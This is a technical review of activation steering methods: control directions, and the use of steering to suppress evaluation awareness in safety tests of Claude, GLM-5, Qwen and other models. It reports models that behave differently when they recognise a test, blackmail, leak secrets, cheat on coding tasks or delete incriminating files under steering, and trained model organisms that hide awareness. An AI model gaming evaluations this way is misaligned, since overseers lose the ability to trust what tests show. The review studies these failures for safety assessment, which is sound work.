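All of these experiments used small models. Wu and colleagues compared templates only in models with up to about 160 million parameters, and Guo and colleagues went up to 1.5 billion. Results may be less stable in larger models. On IOI, Méloux and colleagues found a bootstrap overlap of 0.67 for GPT-2 small, but 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models, which are about ten times as large. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

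The tasks are equally narrow. Each has an answer that the experimenter can score from the next token alone, and a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one in a controlled way. Refusal and deception usually span many tokens, and there is no obvious way to corrupt a request so that an honest model would lie. Guo and colleagues suggest summing the logit differences over all the tokens of a correct and an incorrect answer, but have not tried it. The experimenter would still have to write both answers in advance, and a model can use many different wordings to deceive someone in free text.

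## Control experiments with random and unrelated directions

A steering effect can hold for every prompt, layer and strength a team tries and still have a different cause than the team thinks. Suppose a vector meant to represent honesty makes a model admit more mistakes in every configuration. If almost any vector of that size does the same, the effect is robust but has little to do with honesty. A sensitivity analysis that varies only prompts, layers and strengths can't detect this, so the team also needs control directions, which are random or unrelated vectors applied in the same way as the intended one.

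### Why many directions can have the same effect

For a small push, the change in the model's logits is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the coefficient and $J$ is a matrix of how strongly each logit responds to each activation. If another vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits ($Jv_0=0$), adding any multiple of it to $v$ leaves this change the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) therefore conclude in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors steer equally well, so a behavioural effect can't identify one of them as the model's own representation of a concept. The proof requires a $v_0$ that has no effect on any prompt. Since $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, the equivalence is probably only approximate in practice.

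The experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But a vector of length 1 may be a small addition. Perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector had a substantial effect, moving the next-token logits a further 54% to 105% of the distance that steering had already moved them.

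Steering can also change behaviour simply by disturbing the model. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along one random direction at a strength of 32 lowered the share of outcomes labelled "social" by 7.8 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, steering towards social outcomes raised the share by 33.9 points and steering away lowered it by 24.9. Compared with no steering, the changes were +26.1 and −32.7 points, so the choice of baseline determines which of the two appears to have the larger effect. Testing one random direction isn't enough to tell whether random directions usually lower the share.

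### Four kinds of control

| Control | What it shares with the steering vector | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Random direction in the main activation subspace | Length, and the directions in which activations vary most | Any push along those directions has the effect |
| Vector rebuilt with shuffled labels | Length, training examples and method of construction | The examples or the method have the effect whatever the labels |
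| Any of these, matched on KL divergence | Disturbance of unrelated outputs | The vector does better only because it disturbs the model more |

Random directions are the easiest control to outperform, because in a space with many dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to any given vector. Qwen3-14B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed vector has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or about 0.014. Another control uses directions from the main activation subspace, which are random mixtures of the few directions along which the activations vary most.

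To shuffle the labels, the experimenter flips a coin for each contrastive pair and swaps its positive and negative examples if it lands heads. With $d_i$ as the activation difference for pair $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ as a random sign, the rebuilt vector is

$$v_{\text{shuf}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,d_i$$

Directions fitted to shuffled labels can reveal a problem that random directions miss. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on the answer's real cause. Models were told that an expert had picked a certain wrong option, which made them choose that option far more often. In the strongest case, intervening along a direction fitted to this cue affected the explanation more than random directions with matching geometry did. But directions fitted to shuffled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so only the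 remaining 24% to 39% is evidence that the explanation depends on the cue.

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. KL divergence measures the disturbance directly:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of token $z$ without steering and $q(z)$ is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and about 0.1 if steering changes a choice between two tokens from 50:50 to 71:29. The experimenter averages the divergence over prompts unrelated to the behaviour and adjusts each control's coefficient until its average matches the steering vector's. When the coefficient is small, the divergence grows with its square, so a direction that reaches 0.025 at a coefficient of 2 should reach about 0.1 at 4.

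### An anti-sycophancy vector against 960 controls

The most thorough test so far, *SteerCheck* (2026), combines all four. Luo, Liang and Xuan used contrastive activation addition (CAA) to build a vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and tested it on 128 questions with two possible answers. They compared it with 320 random directions, 320 directions from the subspace of the top eight principal components, and 320 vectors built with shuffled labels. They set each direction's coefficient so that the divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11.

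The steering vector moved the logit difference towards the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on average. Luo and colleagues had decided in advance that it must beat each kind of control at a significance level of 0.01, after correcting for multiple tests:

| Control directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that beat the vector | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
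| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The vector beat the first two kinds of control but narrowly failed against shuffled labels. Four shuffled vectors beat it, and it would have passed if just two had.

Luo and colleagues also required the vector to do better than the controls on the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects on single questions. That effect was −1.50, so steering moved at least seven questions in the wrong direction. The vector failed this test against all three kinds of control, and about 97% of the random directions had a less negative value. Luo and colleagues calibrated only the test of the average, so it is unclear how easily a genuinely specific vector could pass this one. The result still matters for anyone who needs reliable suppression, because the vector's high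 average effect came with larger sign reversals than random directions usually produced.

### Why shuffled vectors keep pointing the same way

A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original, even though shuffling the labels is supposed to remove the concept from the vector. The extreme case in which all pairs have exactly the same activation difference shows why. Shuffling could then change only the length and sign of the average difference, so after rescaling, every shuffled vector would be either the original or its exact opposite.

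Real pairs share only part of their difference. Let $u$ be the direction of the original vector. The spread of the cosines is then approximately

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}}$$

$A$ is the square root of the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along $u$. Adding training pairs doesn't reduce the standard deviation of the cosines, because the shuffled vector's component along $u$ and its total length shrink at the same rate. In the sycophancy experiment, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of training data and layer in two Qwen series, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

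All four shuffled vectors that beat the original had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they are poor evidence that a vector unrelated to sycophancy would work as well. But the overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value. If the labels made no difference, the original would be one more draw from the same distribution, and its chance of being among the top five of 321 would be 5/321, or 0.016. This holds only if the two members of each pair are interchangeable apart from the concept.

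The directions from the main subspace also overlap with the vector. Their cosines with it have a standard deviation of 0.34, which implies that about nine-tenths of the vector's squared length lies within the subspace's eight dimensions.

Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls to see how the effect depends on alignment:

| Average cosine with the vector | Effect, as a share of the vector's own |
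|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine of 0.30 to the vector are more than 70 degrees away from it, but they had almost three-quarters of its effect. The kinds of control pooled here also differ in other ways, so alignment may not explain the whole pattern. Even so, a strong steering effect clearly gives little information about the exact direction.

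The 29% at a cosine of zero is also surprising. A random draw is as likely to give a direction as its opposite, so if the model responded linearly, the effects of random directions would average to zero. Disturbance in general apparently made the model look less sycophantic. The answer format may explain this. In the pairs that Luo and colleagues used to build the vector, the target answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". If the test questions have the same format, anything that weakens the model's tendency to answer yes will count as a reduction in sycophancy.

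### Tests that other vectors pass

The failure would mean little if no vector could pass the tests, so Luo and colleagues ran the full set on two vectors, one for continuing English text in French and one for reducing toxicity, with 512 test items and 999 controls of each kind. The French vector passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while the toxicity vector passed only in DeepSeek.

These tests used an easier form of shuffling, which swapped exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. This cancels the part that all the differences share, so the shuffled vectors should be less aligned with the original. It also excludes the true labelling, which has no swaps, from the possible draws, and this weakens the argument behind the p-value. All three passing results failed a check that allowed for a small violation of the test's assumptions.

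### Misattributions that control directions miss

Outperforming random directions doesn't show whether an anti-sycophancy vector makes a model correct its users or merely contradict them. To distinguish the two, Luo and colleagues presented 64 facts twice, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, steering favoured the correct answer more when the user was wrong than when the user was right. In three of them, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right, as expected of a vector for disagreement.

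In human ratings of free text, steering raised DeepSeek's share of factually correct replies by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without lowering it when the user was right. Qwen's share rose by only 2 points when the user was wrong.

Shuffled-label controls can also fail to distinguish a concept from a preference for a label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model's mistakes fall mostly on one answer class, the difference between its successes and failures will contain a label preference. Shuffling removes both the preference and the concept, so a vector for either one can beat the shuffled version. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, for example, some vectors followed answer letters. A component with 15% of the vector's squared length carried 96% of the letter effect. It also beat random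 controls matched to the covariance of the activations, so the effect was specific to a direction even though that direction represented a letter.

### Unrelated task vectors in Llama and Qwen

Vectors for other tasks or concepts are a different kind of control, because the model responds to them for reasons of its own. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested function vectors, which are built from worked examples of a task. They gave each model ten examples with the answers mixed up, then added the vector to restore the task. In the table, 1 is the gain from copying the final token's activations from a correct prompt into every remaining layer. All the directions have the same length within each model:

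| Direction | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Difference between correct and mixed-up versions of the prompt | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average of such differences over other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, three comparison directions did at least as well, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. Two of the three are weak evidence against specificity because they come from correct examples of the same task and should point in a similar direction to the intended vector. The third, a function vector for a different task, is stronger evidence. Perhaps it worked because both function vectors contain a general instruction to follow the examples.

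All these interventions were very large. The function vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between correct and mixed-up prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened it to match that difference, its effect fell below 0.02 in both models. The two cases also differ in task, layer and coefficient, so the results don't show that Qwen is generally less selective.

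### 109 settings with controls near zero

Raj found a much clearer difference between CAA vectors and controls in tests of seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across 109 combinations of layer and coefficient, steering increased the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. For each combination, Raj also tested 20 random directions of equal length, 20 shuffled vectors, and 20 random directions matched on KL divergence. The average gain was close to zero for every kind of control.

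The 109 settings come from the search described earlier, which limited the loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the search chose no steering in 32 of 56 cases. Of the other 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour on new data, but only nine stayed within the limit. Raising the limit from 3 points to 5 only increased the share of settings that passed both tests from 73% to 77%.

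The limits also protected only what Raj measured. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on a separate set of school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, though most individual drops were within the margin of error. In free text, steering either towards or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A general disturbance would produce this pattern, but Raj ran the control directions only on multiple-choice questions.

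### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the contrast between Raj and SteerCheck comes from how they average results. Raj averages over steering both towards and away from each behaviour, counting movement in the intended direction as a gain. If disturbance always pushes a model towards the same answer, it counts as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, and the two nearly cancel. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that the controls had no effect. SteerCheck averages over steering in one direction only, so a general shift remains visible.

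Comparing the vector with the strongest controls is more informative. Raj reports how often it exceeded the 97.5th percentile of each set of 20. Combining the four models gives these shares of the 109 settings:

| Control | Settings in which the vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 96% |
| Random, matched on KL divergence | 84% |
| Shuffled labels | 72% |

Shuffled vectors are the hardest to beat here too, and in Llama 3.1 the vector exceeded the percentile in only 53% of settings. The vector in SteerCheck beat 316 of 320 shuffled vectors, so it would have met Raj's criterion. At that rate, it would beat all 20 shuffled vectors in a random set about 78% of the time, close to Raj's 72%. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing results under a strict threshold with results under a lenient one.

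The remaining differences between these two studies may come from the type of control. The conflicting result in Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment came from structured directions, which Raj didn't test except for the shuffled vectors. Steering strength may also matter, but no one seems to have varied it together with the type of control. The method of building vectors doesn't explain the differences, since both studies used CAA. Matching on KL divergence doesn't explain them, because Raj's vectors usually beat random directions matched this way. The Qwen family doesn't explain them either, because Raj's vectors for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the percentile for equal-length random directions in every setting, and the function vector in Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment also clearly beat the random direction.

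### Control directions as levels of a factor

A sensitivity analysis can include the type of direction as a factor, with the intended vector as one level and each kind of control as another. Suppose a team measures these invented effects, in percentage points:

| | Low strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|
| Intended vector | 30 | 30 |
| Average control | 5 | 25 |

An analysis of the intended vector alone would show no effect of strength. If the four combinations of direction type and strength are weighted equally, direction type accounts for 53% of the variance, strength for 23.5%, and their interaction for the other 23.5%. The interaction is a concern because the vector outperforms the controls by 25 points at low strength but by only 5 at high strength.

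These percentages depend on how many kinds of control the team includes and how it weights them. A simpler method is to subtract the average control effect from the vector's effect in each configuration and use the difference, which Eftekharizadeh calls specificity, as the outcome. The mean shows how much of the effect is specific to the vector, and the indices show which choices change that amount. In the example, strength has a total index of 1. The team should calculate the difference separately for each kind of control, since a vector may have a larger effect than random directions in every configuration but a larger effect than shuffled vectors in almost none. For a vector that favours one concept over another, Wu and colleagues also require that the vector for the second concept reverse the effect.

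A single control is a noisy baseline. The effects of SteerCheck's random directions had a standard deviation of about 0.75, judging by their mean and 95th percentile. Using one of them as the baseline adds an error of that size to the estimate, while averaging 20 reduces it to about 0.17. Reusing the same control directions across strengths, templates and judges prevents differences between draws from being mistaken for effects of those factors.

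If the team matches controls on KL divergence, it should define intervention strength as the divergence itself, for example 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, and set a separate coefficient for each direction to reach each value. This also puts different layers on a common scale.

Running five controls in each of the 3,584 configurations of the audit described earlier would increase the number of generations from 358,400 to about 2.2 million. Running them in 300 randomly chosen configurations would add only 150,000. That is enough to estimate the average specificity and find out whether it varies widely. If it does, a surrogate model could help identify which factors are responsible.

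## Steering in safety assessments of AI models

Control directions matter most when a developer uses steering to decide how much to trust a safety test. If a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, the score overstates how well it will behave in ordinary use. Assessors therefore steer against the model's internal representation of being tested and check whether it misbehaves more often.

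Either result has two explanations. If misbehaviour increases, the good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test, or the steering may have damaged something else, such as the model's ethical reasoning. If misbehaviour stays the same, the good behaviour may be genuine, or the steering may have left most of the recognition in place. In the simplest case, a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it still recognises a share $a$ of the tests under steering, the assessor measures

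$$\text{measured rate} = (1-a)\,r$$

With $r$ at 20% and $a$ at 60%, the measured rate is only 8%.

### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports steering experiments done before the model's release. The experiments used 14 vectors, ten of which were features from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these features, including "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities", became more active on misalignment tests over the course of training. The researchers found the other six by less systematic methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned being tested. The last four vectors were contrastive, each built from a single pair of prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

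The researchers inhibited one vector at a time by steering in the opposite direction at every token. Their main test used 100 honeypots, artificial work situations that tempt the model into misconduct such as deleting evidence. They also used two other sets of scenarios:

| Test | Unsteered replies that mention testing | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions with a vector inhibited |
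|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 vectors significantly reduced how often the model mentioned testing. The effect on its actions was much less consistent. Because the unsteered model misbehaved on none of the 100 prompts, the steered model must misbehave on at least six for a two-sided sign test to reach significance at the 5% level. For most of the vectors, the count was below six, so inhibiting them individually had no demonstrable effect on the model's actions.

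The controls strengthen the evidence overall. Steering along ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. But Anthropic reports matching controls only for the ten chosen features, not for the four contrastive vectors, which it scaled by a common coefficient without equalising their lengths. One of these vectors, which contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, led the model to delete files that incriminated it. The model did not reason about the deletion, and the researchers acknowledge that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

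The assessment cites as reassuring a comparison with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots without steering. The difference between that and the steered model's 9% is too small to mean much with 100 prompts, since its standard error is about four percentage points. Only one of the two models was steered, too. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have recognised some of the tests, and could have misbehaved more often with the same vectors inhibited. The gap is much larger on research sabotage, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases.

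A second experiment used automated audits with 50 prompts, in which another model plays out a scenario with the tested model over several turns and then rates the tested model's behaviour. Inhibiting either the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the vector for fictional versus real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The tested model mostly followed harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own aims.

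The audits used weaker steering than the honeypots because the model degraded more easily over several turns. The researchers tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without serious degradation, and excluded garbled transcripts. Differences between the two experiments therefore reflect both the scenario and the steering strength. The effect of steering also depends on the stage of training, since an earlier version of the model reacted more strongly, and in some cases its honeypot rate exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4.

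### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used a more uniform design. The researchers steered against four contrastive vectors at every layer, all at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. As controls, they used contrastive vectors built from unrelated sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls are a better match than random features because they were constructed in the same way as the vectors being tested.

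Pushes at successive layers add up in the residual stream, so a strength of 0.1 per layer can produce a much larger total push. With 50 layers and pushes of equal length, the total would be 0.7 activation lengths if the pushes were all perpendicular to each other, and 5 if they all pointed the same way. Strengths from all-layer and single-layer experiments are therefore not comparable.

In the audits, only the vector for testing versus conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The vector for fictional versus real scenarios had a much smaller effect, although it was one of the two most effective in Claude Sonnet 4.5's audits. A vector's effect thus seems to depend on the model, though the steering method also changed. An assessor who tested only the fiction vector on each model would have concluded that evaluation awareness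 mattered much less in the newer model.

Misalignment rates stayed near zero in the scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, whichever vector the researchers inhibited. Scores for deceiving users and for sycophancy also stayed near zero. These low results are reassuring only if the steering removed the model's awareness of the test. The researchers checked this on the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering nearly eliminated explicit mentions of testing. It also substantially reduced how often the oracle's descriptions indicated unstated awareness, but that rate remained fairly high, so $a$ in the formula above was still large.

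The oracle may overestimate how much awareness remained. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested awareness. If each token independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the method would flag 64% of transcripts from a completely unaware model. False alarms within a transcript are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. Running the oracle on ordinary conversations would measure the false-alarm rate directly.

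Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with the same steering strength and kind of control but three new vectors, for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. Inhibiting any of the three moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits. The rate stayed below those of unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. None of the three vectors was used on Opus 4.6, so the results can't show whether evaluation awareness matters more or less in the newer model.

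The problem has not gone away. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than prior models.

### A control vector about bookshelves

Outside researchers cannot steer Claude models, because Anthropic doesn't release their weights. The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute therefore repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a blackmail scenario. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's LessWrong post, describes the results without giving exact rates.

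One control vector, built from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from prompts about evaluation and deployment. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf". When steered towards "top shelf", it often said that it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail anyone.

General disturbance cannot easily explain this, because it should have similar effects in both directions. More likely, the model was close to a tipping point between two actions. Steering in almost any direction would then push it slightly towards one action, and steering the opposite way would push it towards the other. The action a vector pushes towards may be unrelated to the vector's meaning and may vary between scenarios.

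A single scenario is a poor basis for comparing vectors if a control vector's effect changes direction between scenarios. Suppose a control vector typically shifts the blackmail rate by about 30 percentage points, upwards as often as downwards. An assessor who tests one scenario will see a large effect. Averaged over 100 unrelated scenarios, the effect would shrink to about 3 points, whereas a vector that suppresses evaluation awareness should keep most of its effect. Averaging over control vectors instead of scenarios would hide the problem, because their positive and negative effects would cancel.

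The low starting rate could also explain why Anthropic saw no misaligned actions when steering with random features as controls. Adding 2 to the log-odds of misbehaving raises a rate of 30% to 76%, but a rate of 0.1% only to 0.7%, and misbehavior that rare would probably not show up in 100 prompts. The features related to evaluation awareness started from the same low rate, so those that raised it must have had a stronger effect on misbehavior than the random features. Still, the absence of misaligned actions with the random features doesn't show that they had no influence.

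The institute's team found other irregularities. Some effects rose and fell as steering strength increased, and one vector could reduce both mentions of testing and misbehaviour in replies that did not mention testing. Smith reports that the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. In preliminary tests, vectors that changed the model's understanding of the test's purpose seemed at least as effective as those that suppressed its awareness of being tested.

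### Steering towards automated grading

Another experiment shows how much the effect can differ between scenarios. Researchers built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that a script would check its answer, and the other told it that a person would judge it. The researchers added the vector at a single layer and ran many different tests.

Steering towards the script made the model more willing to kill someone in one fictional scenario and to leak company secrets in another, but slightly less willing to blackmail. In text adventure games, it led to more killing and power-seeking but less deception and manipulation. The researchers guess that the model deceived and manipulated less because a script, unlike a person, cannot be manipulated. On 100 coding tasks, the model attempted to cheat 6 times when steered towards the human grader, 11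 times without steering, and 15 times when steered towards the script. A study that used only one of these tests could have reported that the vector makes the model safer or that it makes the model more dangerous, depending on the test.

The prompts also changed two things at once. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the person judged its overall quality. A follow-up check built separate vectors for the grader and the criterion and added a random vector of the same length. The table shows the rate of misbehaviour when steering towards the first pole of each contrast, minus the rate when steering away from it, in percentage points:

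| Direction | Killing, strength 0.1 | Killing, strength 0.3 | Leaking, strength 0.1 | Leaking, strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script versus person | +34 | +70 | +16 | +58 |
| Grader only | 0 | +42 | 0 | +8 |
| Criterion only | +22 | +70 | +42 | +54 |
| Random | +6 | −18 | −16 | −46 |

At low strength, the effect came from the criterion and the identity of the grader made no difference, so the name "automated grader" would be misleading for this vector. At the higher strength, the random vector moved the leaking rate by 46 points, close to the 58 points from the intended vector. This is the same pattern as with the bookshelves in GLM-5, but in a different model and with steering at one layer instead of all of them. The rates appear to come from about 50 runs each, which would give a difference between two rates a standard error of up to 10 points. The 6-point change for killing could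 therefore be noise, but the 46-point change for leaking is too large to be explained that way.

### Thirty-five emotion vectors

One way to deal with unreliable controls is to predict the effects of many vectors. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

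They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which ranged from formatting data to defrauding elderly people, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They calculated the correlation between each emotion vector's activity and these scores, which was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

In the steering test, the researchers added one of 35 emotion vectors at the tokens of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. They added the vector across a band of middle layers, at a strength of 0.5 times the average activation length. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. An activity that gains 212 points should win about 77% of its comparisons with an activity that previously had the same rating. Across all 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated with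 the earlier prediction at 0.85.

A general disturbance would not produce this ordering, because the vectors are built the same way and differ mainly in the emotion. However, the 35 tests are not independent. If most emotion vectors differ along a single axis from pleasant to unpleasant, the correlation largely confirms that axis. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence the rates of blackmail, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and sycophancy. The preference result doesn't establish how widely those effects hold, since choosing between two listed activities is much simpler than acting in a long scenario.

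### Tests with a known answer

No one knows how Claude would behave if it were certain that nobody was testing it, so assessors can't check whether steering reveals that behaviour. Two groups have trained models whose behaviour in that situation is known.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) taught a model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. They trained it on documents describing this habit and a cue that always means a test, then reinforced the habit in evaluation settings. Steering made the model write code during evaluations as it would in deployment. They built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply have captured the artificial habit. This makes the experiment a fair imitation of a real assessment, though adding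 type hints is far simpler than refraining from misconduct.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a model is aware of being evaluated but doesn't say so. Results from the UK AI Security Institute give good reason to distrust stated awareness as a measure. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

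They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They selected the layers and strengths for steering on separate prompts, and ended up with six layers in each direction and pushes of 10% or 12% of the activation length at each. The table gives the share of answers with the sign for six of the 14 datasets they steered:

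| Dataset | Unsteered | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment | Told that it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| SG-Bench, jailbreak prompts | 19.8% | 59.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| WildChat (real user prompts) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
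| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Steering towards deployment reduced the rate on all 14 datasets, but on MMLU the sign still appeared in nine answers out of ten. Steering lowered the log-odds of the sign about as much on MMLU (3.5) as on HarmBench (3.3). Without steering, the model recognised MMLU questions as a test so consistently that this reduction changed the rate little. On BBH, steering had a weaker effect and lowered the log-odds by only 1.0. If this carries over to other models, suppression will be least complete on the most obviously artificial tests, where assessors most need it. The awareness that remained in Claude Opus 4.6 on the contrived blackmail scenario fits this pattern.

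The wording of the contrast matters too. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation reduced the rate on MMLU to 0.1%, but telling it that it was in deployment left the rate at 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A vector built from "evaluation versus deployment" might therefore differ from one built from "evaluation versus no evaluation". On MMLU, their steering vector lowered the rate more than telling the model that it was in deployment, but far less than telling it that it was not in an evaluation.

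The steering direction was also useless for detecting awareness in some cases. On WildChat, steering with it could move the rate from 14.8% to 0.9% or 37.5%, but its activity before the answer predicted the sign of awareness no better than chance (0.477, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Activation oracles did only slightly better than chance overall, with a median of 0.632. This is another reason for caution about the oracle check on Opus 4.6, although that check used a different oracle and model.

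The trained model is seriously limited as a test case because its sign follows recognition of exam-like questions (a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's mentions of this) and not recognition that someone is probing its intentions (−0.09). In the agentic misalignment scenarios, which resemble those in the system cards, the sign appeared in 0.4% of answers even when the prompt announced an evaluation. Success with this model therefore doesn't show that steering works in those scenarios.

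A model's compliance can differ greatly depending on which kind of test it thinks it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined replies in which Qwen3-32B mentioned a test. Under every steering condition, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability than when it thought the user was testing its limits. A vector could therefore change compliance by changing how often the model holds each belief, even if the model mentions tests just as often overall. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates recognising a test from acting on it, with a different direction for each. Steering a specially trained model along a recognition direction made it behave more as it does in evaluations, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned them.

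The direction of the effect can also depend on the model. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness, and the effect on compliance with harmful requests differed between models.

### Factors and claims in each case

The next table sorts the cases by the three strengths of claim defined earlier: the effect exists, it is typical of a stated range, or it holds nearly everywhere in that range.

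| Case | Varied | Fixed | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 14 vectors, test, training stage | Strength within each test | Exists, for more misaligned actions; typical, for fewer mentions of testing on honeypots |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Four vectors, test | Strength, use of all layers | Exists, for one vector in the audits |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Three vectors, type of misbehaviour | Strength, use of all layers, early version of the model | Exists, in the audits |
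| GLM-5 (Smith) | Related and unrelated vectors, strength, sign | Model, blackmail scenario, use of all layers | Exists, but not specific to evaluation awareness |
| Automated grading, Qwen3.6-27B | Test, strength, sign, parts of the contrast | Model, layer | Exists; reversals between tests count against "typical" |
| Emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) | 35 vectors, activities | Model, strength, band of layers | Typical, for stated preferences |
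| Type hints (Hua and colleagues) | Evaluation or deployment setting | Trained model, behaviour | Exists, with a known answer |
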